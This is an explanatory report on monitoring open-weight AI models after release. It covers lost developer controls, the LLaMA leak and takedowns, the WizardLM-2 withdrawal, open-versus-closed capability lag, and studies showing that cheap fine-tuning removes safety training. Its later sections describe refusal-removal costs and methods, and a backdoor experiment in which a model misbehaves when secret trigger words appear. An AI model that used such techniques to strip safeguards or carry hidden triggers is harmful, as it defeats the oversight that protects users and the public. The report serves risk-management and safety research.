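# Monitoring open-weight AI models after release, when they cannot be recalled

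## What a developer loses when the weights are published

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model can turn its inputs into useful text, images or code. Anyone who has the file can run, copy and change the model, and the developer has no technical means of getting the file back. Copies run on machines the developer cannot reach, so monitoring the model after release means finding out from outside what people have made from the weights, what the altered versions can do and whether anyone is using them for harm.

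The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). An API (application programming interface) lets other people's software send requests to a model on the provider's servers and receive answers without access to the weights. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a platform for storing and sharing models, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and gives the few lines of code that load them. At one byte per parameter, the file is about 2.8 terabytes, so most people who want to run the model will have to rent the hardware. Their requests will go to the rented machine and stay there, so Moonshot still won't receive them.

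"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes levels of access ranging from models nobody outside the company can use, through apps and APIs, to downloadable weights, and finally to weights published with training data and code under a free licence. Few developers release that much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the account of training data required by the standard definition of open source AI. Outsiders usually have to test such a model to find out what it learned.

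Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples, to fit it to a task such as drafting legal documents or writing up medical notes. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In an update on technical safeguards, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common form of safety training, in which people rate the model's answers and the model then trains on the ratings. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to resist them. Safety training works by changing the weights, as fine-tuning does, so anyone who holds the weights can change them again and fine-tune the refusals away.

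### Control by control

A provider that keeps its weights private has safeguards in two places. The model's trained tendency to refuse some requests is in the weights. Filters, logs and account rules are in the software around the model, which is not included when the weights are published.

| Control | What an API provider can do | What remains after download |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Record requests and answers, and search them for misuse | Logs from the developer's own API only. Companies that host the model for customers may keep theirs; private machines send back nothing |
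| Input and output filters | Block a harmful request before it reaches the model, or a harmful answer before it reaches the user | The developer can publish filters with the weights, and any user can switch them off |
| Identity checks and account bans | Find out who the customer is and cut off those who break the rules | A download page can ask for a name. A ban does nothing to a copy the user already has |
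| Rate limits | Cap the number of requests, which slows misuse on a large scale | The user's budget for hardware sets the only limit |
| Refusals | Retrain the model when somebody finds a way round them | They travel with the weights and last until someone trains them out |
| Fixes | Change the model on the server, so that every user has the new version at once | The developer can publish a corrected version, and each user decides whether to install it |
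| Shutdown | Stop serving the model or go back to an earlier one | The developer or platform can close the download page. Existing copies keep working |

Some measures remain available to a developer after the weights are downloaded. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a survey of methods by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), rates filters shipped with the weights as trivial to disable but still recommends them, because they guard against accidents and unskilled misuse and give product builders tools they can use. But most of the remaining measures depend on the user's cooperation, which the users of greatest concern will not give.

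### Seeing, correcting and withdrawing

People often say that a developer "loses control" of an open-weight model. That phrase runs together three losses with different remedies.

The developer cannot see how people use the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. The developer can learn little about use from that figure, because one company can serve thousands of customers from a single download, and an automated system can download the same file every night.

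The developer cannot correct copies that others have downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could only have published a repaired model and asked people to switch. Anyone who builds a product on the weights also inherits their faults. Casper and colleagues add that an open-weight model often passes through many parties, in several jurisdictions, before it reaches a user. Any of them can insert a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers), and it becomes hard to establish who is responsible for the damage.

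A developer cannot fully withdraw a model once its weights are public, as Meta learned when its LLaMA weights leaked in 2023. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing the model from hosting platforms still significantly hinders casual malicious users, although a motivated person can find a copy that somebody has stored or uploaded elsewhere. AISI's survey suggests that releasing a safer replacement can also make the removed model obsolete sooner.

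A developer who treats tracking copies of a model and correcting them as one problem will tend to choose the wrong tool. A fingerprint that shows which model a suspicious file came from helps with tracking, but it doesn't correct the file. A takedown slows the spread, but it may make copies harder to track, because they then move from a platform with public download counts to private drives and file-sharing networks where nobody counts downloads.

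### What openness gives in return

Developers who publish weights give up these controls for substantial benefits. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Bengio and colleagues point out that published weights let people with far less money study such a model and build on it, such as by adapting it to minority languages that no large company serves. More outsiders can also look for faults, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find them. Casper and colleagues cite the independent safety research that followed the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier at the time. AISI does some of its safety research on open-weight models because that work requires access to the weights.

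A clinic or law firm that runs the model on its own computers doesn't have to send confidential records to anyone else. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model is small enough to fit on the phone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also lists as a benefit of open weights that they spread the capacity to develop, evaluate and govern AI beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories.

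Some of these benefits to users are the same changes that the table lists as losses to the developer. No provider can read the clinic's requests, or change or retire the model on which the clinic has built its system. A monitoring scheme that let the developer observe every copy again would remove much of the reason people wanted open weights.

Bengio and colleagues write that the benefits of publishing weights may outweigh the risks for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", depending on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites this judgement but omits the limit on capability, although it covers frontier models, which are the least likely to meet it.

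### How far open models trail closed ones

Monitors can use the lag between closed and open models to estimate when an ability now available only through an API will be available for download. That lag has been shrinking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

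The two ends of that range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the best open model of the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran it on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network where an attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations than short tasks. The step at which a model stalls also doesn't show whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The simulated networks have no active defenders, unlike well-protected real ones. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

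Two later measurements put GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next release, roughly five to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, found that it scored where closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier on an index of hacking ability kept by the research group Epoch AI. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that it was strong at building complete software exploits about five months after Anthropic had announced the first model with that skill. They were writing for Anthropic, a competitor that sells closed models.

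Open models vary widely in how far they trail closed models in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached its score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December 2026.

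Anyone who quotes such a figure should give its subject and date. The assessment of GLM-5.2 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the model about four months behind on hacking and six months behind overall. The lag also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro's had grown from 64 days to 93 by 3 December, though the model had not changed. All these comparisons use closed models that the public can buy. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the true lag could be longer. The public figure is still the useful one for planning, and it suggests that a model as capable as what a closed provider sells today will be downloadable in roughly two to seven months.

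### Marginal risk

Some people conclude from a narrow gap that open models have become dangerous, and others that a new one hardly matters because people can already get the same ability elsewhere. Both sides use the concept of marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Estimating it means comparing the world with the release to the world without it.

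How much capability a release adds for attackers depends on which models are counted as already available. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, in July 2026, just before Kimi K3's weights came out. On "The Last Ones", it reached step 17 of the attack on average, while the most capable American closed models reached step 28.5 and GLM-5.2, which was already downloadable, reached step 11. Kimi K3 therefore added nothing beyond the closed models, but it went six steps further than the downloadable model and completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. The testers had switched off the closed models' external safeguards, which are on in the public versions. The closed models therefore belong in the baseline only to the extent that an attacker can get past those safeguards, and the downloadable models are usually the better comparison for judging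 misuse.

A comparison of open and closed models should also include price. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, cost $0.28 per task at list prices, compared with $12.50 for the closed model it matched, on tasks that both solved every time.

Bengio and colleagues also note that small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose a reviewer rejects any release that adds at least one unit of risk, and ten releases in a row add 0.8 each. All ten pass because each is compared with a baseline that includes the earlier releases, yet the total risk rises by eight units. A monitor should therefore also compare each release with a fixed baseline, such as the models available on a chosen date.

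### The order of the work

Most of the available methods apply before the weights are published. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in five groups, and four of the groups concern work done before full release.

- **Training data.** Developers can filter dangerous material out before training. In some experiments this greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats; one attempt on gpt-oss did not work. Even a model that never learned a subject can answer questions about it when the user pastes in a textbook.
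- **Resistance to tampering.** Researchers are looking for safety training that survives hostile fine-tuning, without much success so far.
- **Tests under tampering.** The survey found only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.
- **Staged deployment.** A developer can keep part of a model on its own servers for a time, at the price of delay in every answer. Another idea is to release the model in encrypted form, but current methods cope with tens of millions of parameters, against Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion.
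- **Provenance and forensics.** After release, investigators need to establish which model a file came from and what people have done to it since.

AISI's technical staff rate data filtering and audits with full access to the weights as two of the most important methods, and both should be done before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also concludes that such work should come before release, because a release cannot be undone.

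Monitoring starts well before the upload, with a study of earlier attempts to take weights back, which shows how fast copies spread and what a takedown achieves. While the weights are still private, testers strip the safety training from a copy and measure what the model will then do. The developer widens access in steps, with time to stop between them. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). From the day of release, the monitor counts the derivatives on hosting platforms, identifies those that do not name their origin, re-tests the ones that matter and searches for misuse in places other than usage logs. The plan for responding to a dangerous derivative, including whom to call at each platform, also has to be ready before the upload.

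## What happened when developers tried to take weights back

Meta and Microsoft both tried to take back model weights, and neither succeeded. After someone leaked the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA in March 2023, Meta had a firm press its copyright claim. In April 2024, Microsoft withdrew a model called WizardLM-2 within hours of its own researchers publishing it by mistake.

### From a research release to a public torrent

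Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered it under a noncommercial licence to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. Applicants filled in a Google form, and Meta said it would decide on each application separately "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". According to the setup notes in the code repository, Meta's *LLaMA*, successful applicants would be emailed a download link, which they pasted into a script to fetch the weights.

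About a week later, a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent of the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A torrent shares a file directly between users' computers. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* date the post to Friday 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates it to the Thursday, at about 9:45 p.m. Indian time. Time zones don't explain the difference, because it was still Thursday in the United States at that hour.

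Somebody then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, a code-sharing site where anyone can suggest a change to a public project. The suggestion was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently" and came with a link to Meta's application form. On 4 March another user suggested adding links to copies on Hugging Face.

Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, confirmed to The Verge that the leaked files matched the official version. Meta would not discuss the leak's source and said only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process".

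The leaker had mistakenly left their personal download link in the torrent, and it still worked. That weekend Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher with the GitHub username shawwn, published a script in the repository *llama-dl* that used the link. For a few hours strangers could download LLaMA from Meta's own servers, much faster than through the torrent. Then Meta closed the link, at 2:43 a.m. Chicago time according to Presser's note in an archived version of the page. By 3:58 Presser had copied all the files to a commercial storage service and changed the script to download from there.

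Closing the link was the only measure Meta could take without anyone's help, and its effect lasted 75 minutes. The link could also be used to identify the leaker, since Meta had issued it to one applicant. According to Analytics India Magazine, Meta had put an identifier in the link to trace leaks. Tracing may deter future leakers, but it does not affect copies that other people already hold.

### Takedown notices and their limits

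On 6 March Meta filed requests to remove copies of LLaMA from Hugging Face, and Hugging Face complied. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, also warned users against uploading the weights. Accounts of these first requests conflict. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a notice Delangue posted, which called the upload an "unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties", but describes the notice as coming from GitHub. Vice found the repository offline.

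Two weeks later, Meta asked GitHub to remove the repository containing Presser's script and act against the account holder. OpSec Online sent the request on Meta's behalf as a *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March. Meta also alleged that most of the repository's forks (copies made by other users) infringed to the same extent, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. These repositories held a short program that downloaded the weights from somewhere else.

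GitHub restored the material after Presser filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect it, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which was summarising a report by Business Insider. Meta appears to have taken no further legal action. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site waits 10 to 14 days after a counter-notice and then restores the content unless the copyright owner sues. (The DMCA, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, is the US law that governs these notices.) A lawsuit could have forced a court to decide whether model weights can be copyrighted. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns that facts, including data, are generally not copyrightable. Meta also had a reason to avoid the question because, as critics quickly pointed out, it had trained its models on other people's copyrighted work without permission.

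A monitor who plans to rely on copyright notices should therefore ask a lawyer beforehand whether the claim would survive a challenge. Even with a sound claim, the monitor needs somewhere to send the notice. The notice must specify where the material is, typically by giving a web address, according to the Mass Law Blog. Hugging Face and GitHub each had an address for notices, staff to read them and the ability to delete the files.

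The leaker used BitTorrent, a system in which each person who downloads a file can pass pieces of it on to others. The link contains a hash, which is a short string calculated from the files' contents, and the addresses of trackers, which are servers that help users find each other but do not host the files. The user's software then fetches matching files from other users' computers. Closing a tracker would not have deleted any copies, and the software can also find other users without one. Deleting the original 4chan post would have removed only one copy of the link, which people had already pasted elsewhere. To stop the torrent, Meta would have had to disconnect everyone who was sharing it, in every country, and any one of them could have started it again.

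The hash also let strangers check that a copy was complete. When Presser opened the torrent in a folder of files downloaded by the faster route, the software confirmed they were identical and began sharing them at once. People could therefore share copies from a private server over the public network, and vice versa.

Copies also reappeared on hosts that had complied with removal requests. A page on Hugging Face, Neko-Institute-of-Science's *LLaMA-7B-HF*, offered the smallest LLaMA model in a format that common software could load, along with a torrent of all four sizes labelled 4 April 2023, four weeks after Meta's first requests. Removing the files named in a notice does not commit a host to searching for later uploads. Converting a model to another format also changes the hash, so a simple check for identical files would miss the new copy.

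The size of the files did little to stop people from downloading them. The four models totaled 235 gigabytes, about two bytes per parameter. Presser timed the download at 98 minutes from the private server and estimated six hours by torrent. At the private server's speed, the 2.8-terabyte file of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about 19 hours, which would only inconvenience a determined user.

### Why a gated download cannot be reversed

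Meta could have widened or closed its application process as it learned more, as in a cautious staged release, but closing it would only have stopped new approvals. Every approved applicant had already downloaded a full working copy, and Meta had no more power over those copies than over the ones on 4chan.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients, and one leak is enough to make everyone else's restraint irrelevant. Suppose each recipient has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of letting the file out, through malice or a badly secured laptop. The probability of at least one leak is then about 10 per cent with 100 recipients and about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999^1000) with 1,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but the calculation shows why careful vetting of individuals does not keep a large programme safe.

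Chris Meserole, who then directed an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up "in the worst place of all". The public still had little access, while any malicious person who looked for the model could get it. Researchers who obeyed the licence waited for approval or negotiated with Meta, while those who ignored it started work at once. Stella Biderman, the director of the research group EleutherAI, worried about trust between companies and academics, and told The Verge that leaks like this would make it harder for people to release things.

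Meta's next model, Llama 2, came with download links that expired after 24 hours and a certain number of downloads, according to Meta's instructions. An expiry date would have blocked Presser's first script, but it has no effect on files that someone has already downloaded. A developer that at first offers a model only through an API can later withdraw access.

### What people built in the following weeks

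LLaMA was hard to use at first because Meta had not trained it to hold a conversation or follow instructions. Biderman expected computing power to be the "number one constraint" on its use, since most people did not own hardware that could run the largest version.

The memory requirement fell almost immediately. The smallest version at first needed nearly 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, Analytics India Magazine reported. Users reduced this by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits at a small loss of accuracy. Seven billion weights take 28 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight and 7 gigabytes at 8 bits. Over the first weekend, people got the model running on a single consumer graphics card. One user reported running the 65-billion-parameter version on one rented processor for $1.50 an hour, in a comment that Presser copied onto the repository page.

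On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software for running LLaMA on ordinary computers. Simon Willison got the 13-billion-parameter version working on a MacBook, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In April another contributor, Justine (2023), described a change that made the program load models faster, and told new users to request access to the weights from Meta. The software did more than any single upload to make the leaked files useful, but it contained no weights, so a notice about unauthorised copies of LLaMA gave no grounds to remove it.

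Fine-tuning added the conversational ability that LLaMA lacked. In mid-March a team at Stanford announced Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model that followed instructions. The researchers used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 example instructions with answers, for less than $500, then trained LLaMA on them for less than $100. At the end of the month researchers from Berkeley and other universities announced Vicuna, trained on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. They said training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300. Both projects cost little because Meta had already paid for the original training, which was the expensive part.

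Both teams were academics of the kind Meta gave access to, and neither needed the leak. They also tried to respect the licence. *Runaway LLaMA* reported that Stanford withheld Alpaca's weights while it talked to Meta. Stanford did publish the training examples and code. The Vicuna team released only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, so users had to add them to a copy of the original. Before the leak, this would have restricted Vicuna to people Meta had approved. By April, anyone could download the original weights from the torrent and repeat Stanford's training method on them for a few hundred dollars.

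Within five weeks of the leak, recalling LLaMA would have required finding the original in several formats, compressed versions at different precisions, and fine-tuned models with new names. A list of the original files' hashes would have caught few of these, because changing a single weight changes a file's hash.

### Predicted and documented harm

When the leak became public, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". According to CyberScoop, the model could easily produce spam and disinformation, but more specialised misuse would take some skill in fine-tuning. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that because nobody fully knew what such models could do, each wide release risked someone discovering a dangerous ability in a model that was already widely available.

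The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in The Verge, wrote that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use of language models, but that there seemed to be no documented cases. They did not count students who cheated or websites that published careless AI articles, because those people did not intend harm. They wrote this no later than the week LLaMA leaked, so it describes the period before the model had spread.

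Presser pointed to GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had caused similar alarm in 2019 but no wide-scale harm in the four years since. The comparison held up fairly well for LLaMA, which struggled to match ChatGPT. But Presser conceded that open access to such models might become dangerous within ten years.

Early reports of misuse concerned extremist and hateful text more than fraud. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned the 13-billion-parameter model into a chatbot on the messaging service Discord, where people prompted it to produce hate speech. *Runaway LLaMA* noted that Ortega said his copy was a legitimate download. If so, preventing the leak would not have stopped the chatbot. In June 2023, *‘RedPilled AI’* (Siegel, 2023) called such technology a new weapon for online radicalisation on 4chan.

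In 2024 it emerged that Chinese university researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, had built a chatbot called ChatBIT for military tasks such as intelligence analysis. GZERO Media's *Meta’s AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* names the base model as Llama 2 but dates its release to February 2023, when the original LLaMA came out, so the weights could have come from the leak or from one of Meta's later open releases. Outsiders learned about ChatBIT because its makers described it in a paper, which Reuters then reported.

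The lack of a visible wave of phishing after the LLaMA leak is weak evidence that none occurred. An email written with LLaMA looks like one written with any other model, and Meta had no logs from private copies to search. Criminals in 2023 also had other language models to choose from, so even a measured rise in phishing would not have shown how much the leak contributed. The record does support the narrower conclusion that the leak of this model did not cause a disaster large enough to be obvious without logs. We can infer little from this about the harm that could follow the leak of a model that can write complete software exploits.

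### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They criticised the safeguards around LLaMA's release as minimal and asked how Meta had assessed the risks beforehand. They complained that LLaMA would write a message for a fraudster posing as somebody's son and begging for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. LLaMA had not been given safety training to make it refuse such requests.

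Meta did not publicly change course. In March it had said that it would continue its open research, according to Guzman (2023), *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate*. On 18 July, six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta and Microsoft released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. On its repository page, *Llama 2*, Meta invited "individuals, creators, researchers and businesses of all sizes" to use the model. The release included chat versions with safety training, which answered one of the senators' complaints. In a letter to the US Copyright Office about Llama 3, Meta (2024) described the licences for both models as "open-source style".

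Meta had favoured wide access before the leak, so the leak may not be what pushed the company into openness. Llama 2 probably did more than the takedowns to reduce the importance of the leaked files, because most people who wanted a Llama model could now get a better one legally. But people who preferred the original because it didn't refuse requests could still download it by torrent.

### WizardLM-2, a release withdrawn within hours

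Microsoft's task was simpler than Meta's, at least in principle, because nobody had stolen anything and Microsoft controlled the official pages. A team at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2 on Monday 15 April 2024, according to the model card reproduced in a later copy, Microsoft's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024). OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, a company's account from the same week, also gives Monday. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, quoting The Information, gives Tuesday, but the model card is better evidence for the release date, and Tuesday 16 April is the date of the team's apology.

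In that apology, which FavTutor reproduced, the researchers wrote that they had "accidentally missed an item required in the model release process". The item was toxicity testing, which measures how readily a model produces offensive or harmful text. They said they had not released a model for months and did not know the new procedure. An employee told The Information that Microsoft required approval from an internal Deployment Safety Board before any model was released. The stated reason was the missed test, and the team did not report that anyone had found WizardLM-2 dangerous. Microsoft declined to comment for 404 Media's article, *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

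Users noticed that the files were missing before they knew why. One commenter on the release post by WizardLM, the team's name on Hugging Face, accused the platform of censorship, although Microsoft itself had removed the model. Several people had already downloaded the weights, and they uploaded them again to GitHub and Hugging Face.

Microsoft had a weaker legal position than Meta because the WizardLM-2 team had announced the 8x22B and 7B versions under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets recipients redistribute what they receive and that the licensor cannot revoke at will. Meta could argue that nobody had permission to share LLaMA, but people who re-uploaded WizardLM-2 could cite the permission given in its release.

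Commercial hosts kept the model in use after Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI, which rented out access to open models, had put it online just before the withdrawal. The company kept it available under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so a monitor who searched OctoAI's list of models for "WizardLM" could have missed it. OctoAI also ran its own toxicity test. Another host, DeepInfra, offered the model under Microsoft's name for it, at $0.48 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). DeepInfra's *WizardLM-2-8x22B* gives 16 April as the date of the version it served. Customers of either company could use the model without finding a copy, downloading it or owning suitable hardware.

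*Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* (ethanc8, 2024), a list of addresses for copies begun on 26 April, warned readers that nobody had checked the copies against the originals. Microsoft's removal of the official files had made that check harder, because users no longer had an authoritative version to compare with, and someone could have altered a copy. A developer can avoid this problem by publishing the hashes of its files at release and leaving them up if it later removes the files.

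### What a takedown does achieve

A takedown makes a model harder to get for people who have only a casual interest in it. Presser's script mainly offered convenience, since it replaced a torrent download with one command. While the repository was offline, a curious user had to learn about torrents or find another copy, and some presumably gave up. Bengio and colleagues' judgement that removal hinders casual malicious users fits both cases, although neither shows how many people it stopped. The effect also depends on whether other hosts still offer the model. It was probably small for WizardLM-2, because two companies kept offering the model as a service.

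In the first hours, speed matters more than legal power. When Meta closed the leaked link, it affected every user of Presser's script at once. Its formal notice to GitHub came two weeks later and covered 403 repositories. A quick deletion could work if nobody has copied the files yet, which is a good reason to watch a new release closely on its first day. A regulator with the legal power to order a recall would also have to act before anyone copied the files.

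Takedowns also leave evidence. GitHub publishes the notices it receives in full, except for personal details, so anyone can read when Meta complained, which repository it complained about and how many copies the complaint covered. The 6 March request is known mainly through quotation, and accounts disagree about which platform received it. If a developer publishes its own notices, with dates, addresses and file hashes, later investigators can see where copies appeared and recognise the same files elsewhere.

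## Test how easily the safety training comes off

Developers cannot recall published weights, so they have to find out before release what a model will do once someone has removed its safeguards. They have more often reported how well the finished model refuses harmful requests. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of refusals in biology, gives such scores for 52 models. Among the open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored highest at 47.1 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.1 lowest at 5.6 per cent, and none came near the best closed models. These scores apply to models as shipped, so they reveal little about what a determined attacker could do by modifying one. A year earlier, OpenAI's own researchers had reduced gpt-oss-120b's refusals to almost nothing with only some extra training.

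### Why refusals are a thin layer

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Safety training comes later, uses far fewer examples and leaves in place most of the knowledge the model would need to comply with a harmful request. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that called the effect of fine-tuning a "wrapper" around largely unchanged abilities.

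In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards from five of Meta's Llama 3 models and measured the models' willingness to answer dangerous requests separately from their knowledge. Before removal, most of the models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous requests about biology. Afterwards they complied with up to 95 per cent. The researchers also tested knowledge related to biological weapons, using multiple-choice questions harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. Those scores barely changed, which shows that Meta's safety training had taught the models to refuse but had not reduced what they knew.

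*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines about its own release, cites two studies of how models refuse requests. One traced refusals to a single direction in the model's internal activity, and the other found them concentrated in the first few words of an answer. Refusals that depend on so little are easy to disrupt, on purpose or by accident.

### What removal cost in 2023, and since

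Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models on 10 to 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They then tested the models on 330 other harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 for harm. They reported the share of answers with the worst grade, a stricter measure than the share of requests the model failed to refuse.

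Training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised the share of test prompts that drew harmful responses from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent. For the smallest Llama 2-Chat model, the share rose from 0.3 to 50 per cent with ten examples and to 80 per cent with a hundred.

The researchers altered GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites this result to argue that restricting open weights misses the real weakness, because any provider that sells fine-tuning has it too. Those providers do share the weakness, but they can still act after release. The researchers warned OpenAI before they published, and it could inspect customers' training examples, improve its checks and close accounts. Meta could do nothing about the copies of Llama 2 that people already had. OpenAI's controls were not guaranteed to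 work, however, and its checks at the time had flagged none of the hundred harmful examples.

In the same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, also undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2-Chat model, which had been the most capable open-weight model at its release. They used one graphics processor and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the training examples. On their test of 783 harmful requests, the original model refused 744 (95 per cent) and the altered model refused 5 (0.6 per cent). A person read all the altered model's answers in case the automatic count had missed refusals.

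Lermen and his co-authors also checked whether they had damaged the model. Its score on a broad test of academic knowledge went from 62 to 63 per cent, so an attacker would have lost no performance. They kept the altered weights and the training examples private, and urged developers to assess the risk of fine-tuning before publishing weights. Meta's paper on Llama 2 had described the model's safety training at length but had not discussed the possibility that someone might train it away.

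The cost of removing safety training then fell sharply. *Badllama 3* (2024) reported removing it from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and from the 8-billion-parameter version for less than 50 cents. According to the paper, the job had taken hundreds of processor-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023. Very large models still cost more to alter. Dombrowski and colleagues' standard tools could not handle the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on their eight high-end processors, so they had to write separate code and work on a compressed version. These extra steps would inconvenience a hobbyist but would not stop a criminal group with money.

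Even if safety training is easy to remove, not everyone will remove it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that many users will lack the skill or the motive, and identifies highly motivated attackers as the greater concern. Refusals therefore still discourage casual misuse, at least by people who don't download a copy that someone else has already altered.

### Fine-tuning that weakens refusals by accident

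Qi and colleagues also trained both models on popular collections of harmless instructions, as a company might when adapting a model to its work. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of answers given the worst grade rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent with one collection and from 4.5 to 23.9 per cent with another. For the small Llama 2-Chat model, it rose from below 1 per cent to between 12 and 19 per cent, depending on the collection. These effects are much smaller than those of deliberate removal, but people who train a model on harmless instructions have no reason to look for them.

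The researchers suggested that new training may overwrite some of what the model learned in safety training, and that training a model to be helpful may conflict with training it to decline harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds that the fine-tuned model still carries an internal signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. On this account, the model still detects harmful requests but no longer refuses them.

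Mixing safety examples into the new training data partly remedies this. Adding 500 of them reduced the rate from 31.8 per cent to 19.7 per cent, still well above the original 5.5 per cent. Developers could publish such examples with their open-weight models, and writers of training software could include them by default, but no one can make users keep them.

These results make it harder for a monitor to interpret a refusal test on a derivative. A model's maker may not have meant to remove the safeguards even if its refusal rate is low, and a model with a high rate may still be unsafe. The same researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to behave well unless a request contained a few secret words. It gave worst-grade answers to 4.2 per cent of requests without the words, close to the original model's rate, and to 63.3 per cent of the same requests with the words added.

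### Why the gap grows with the model

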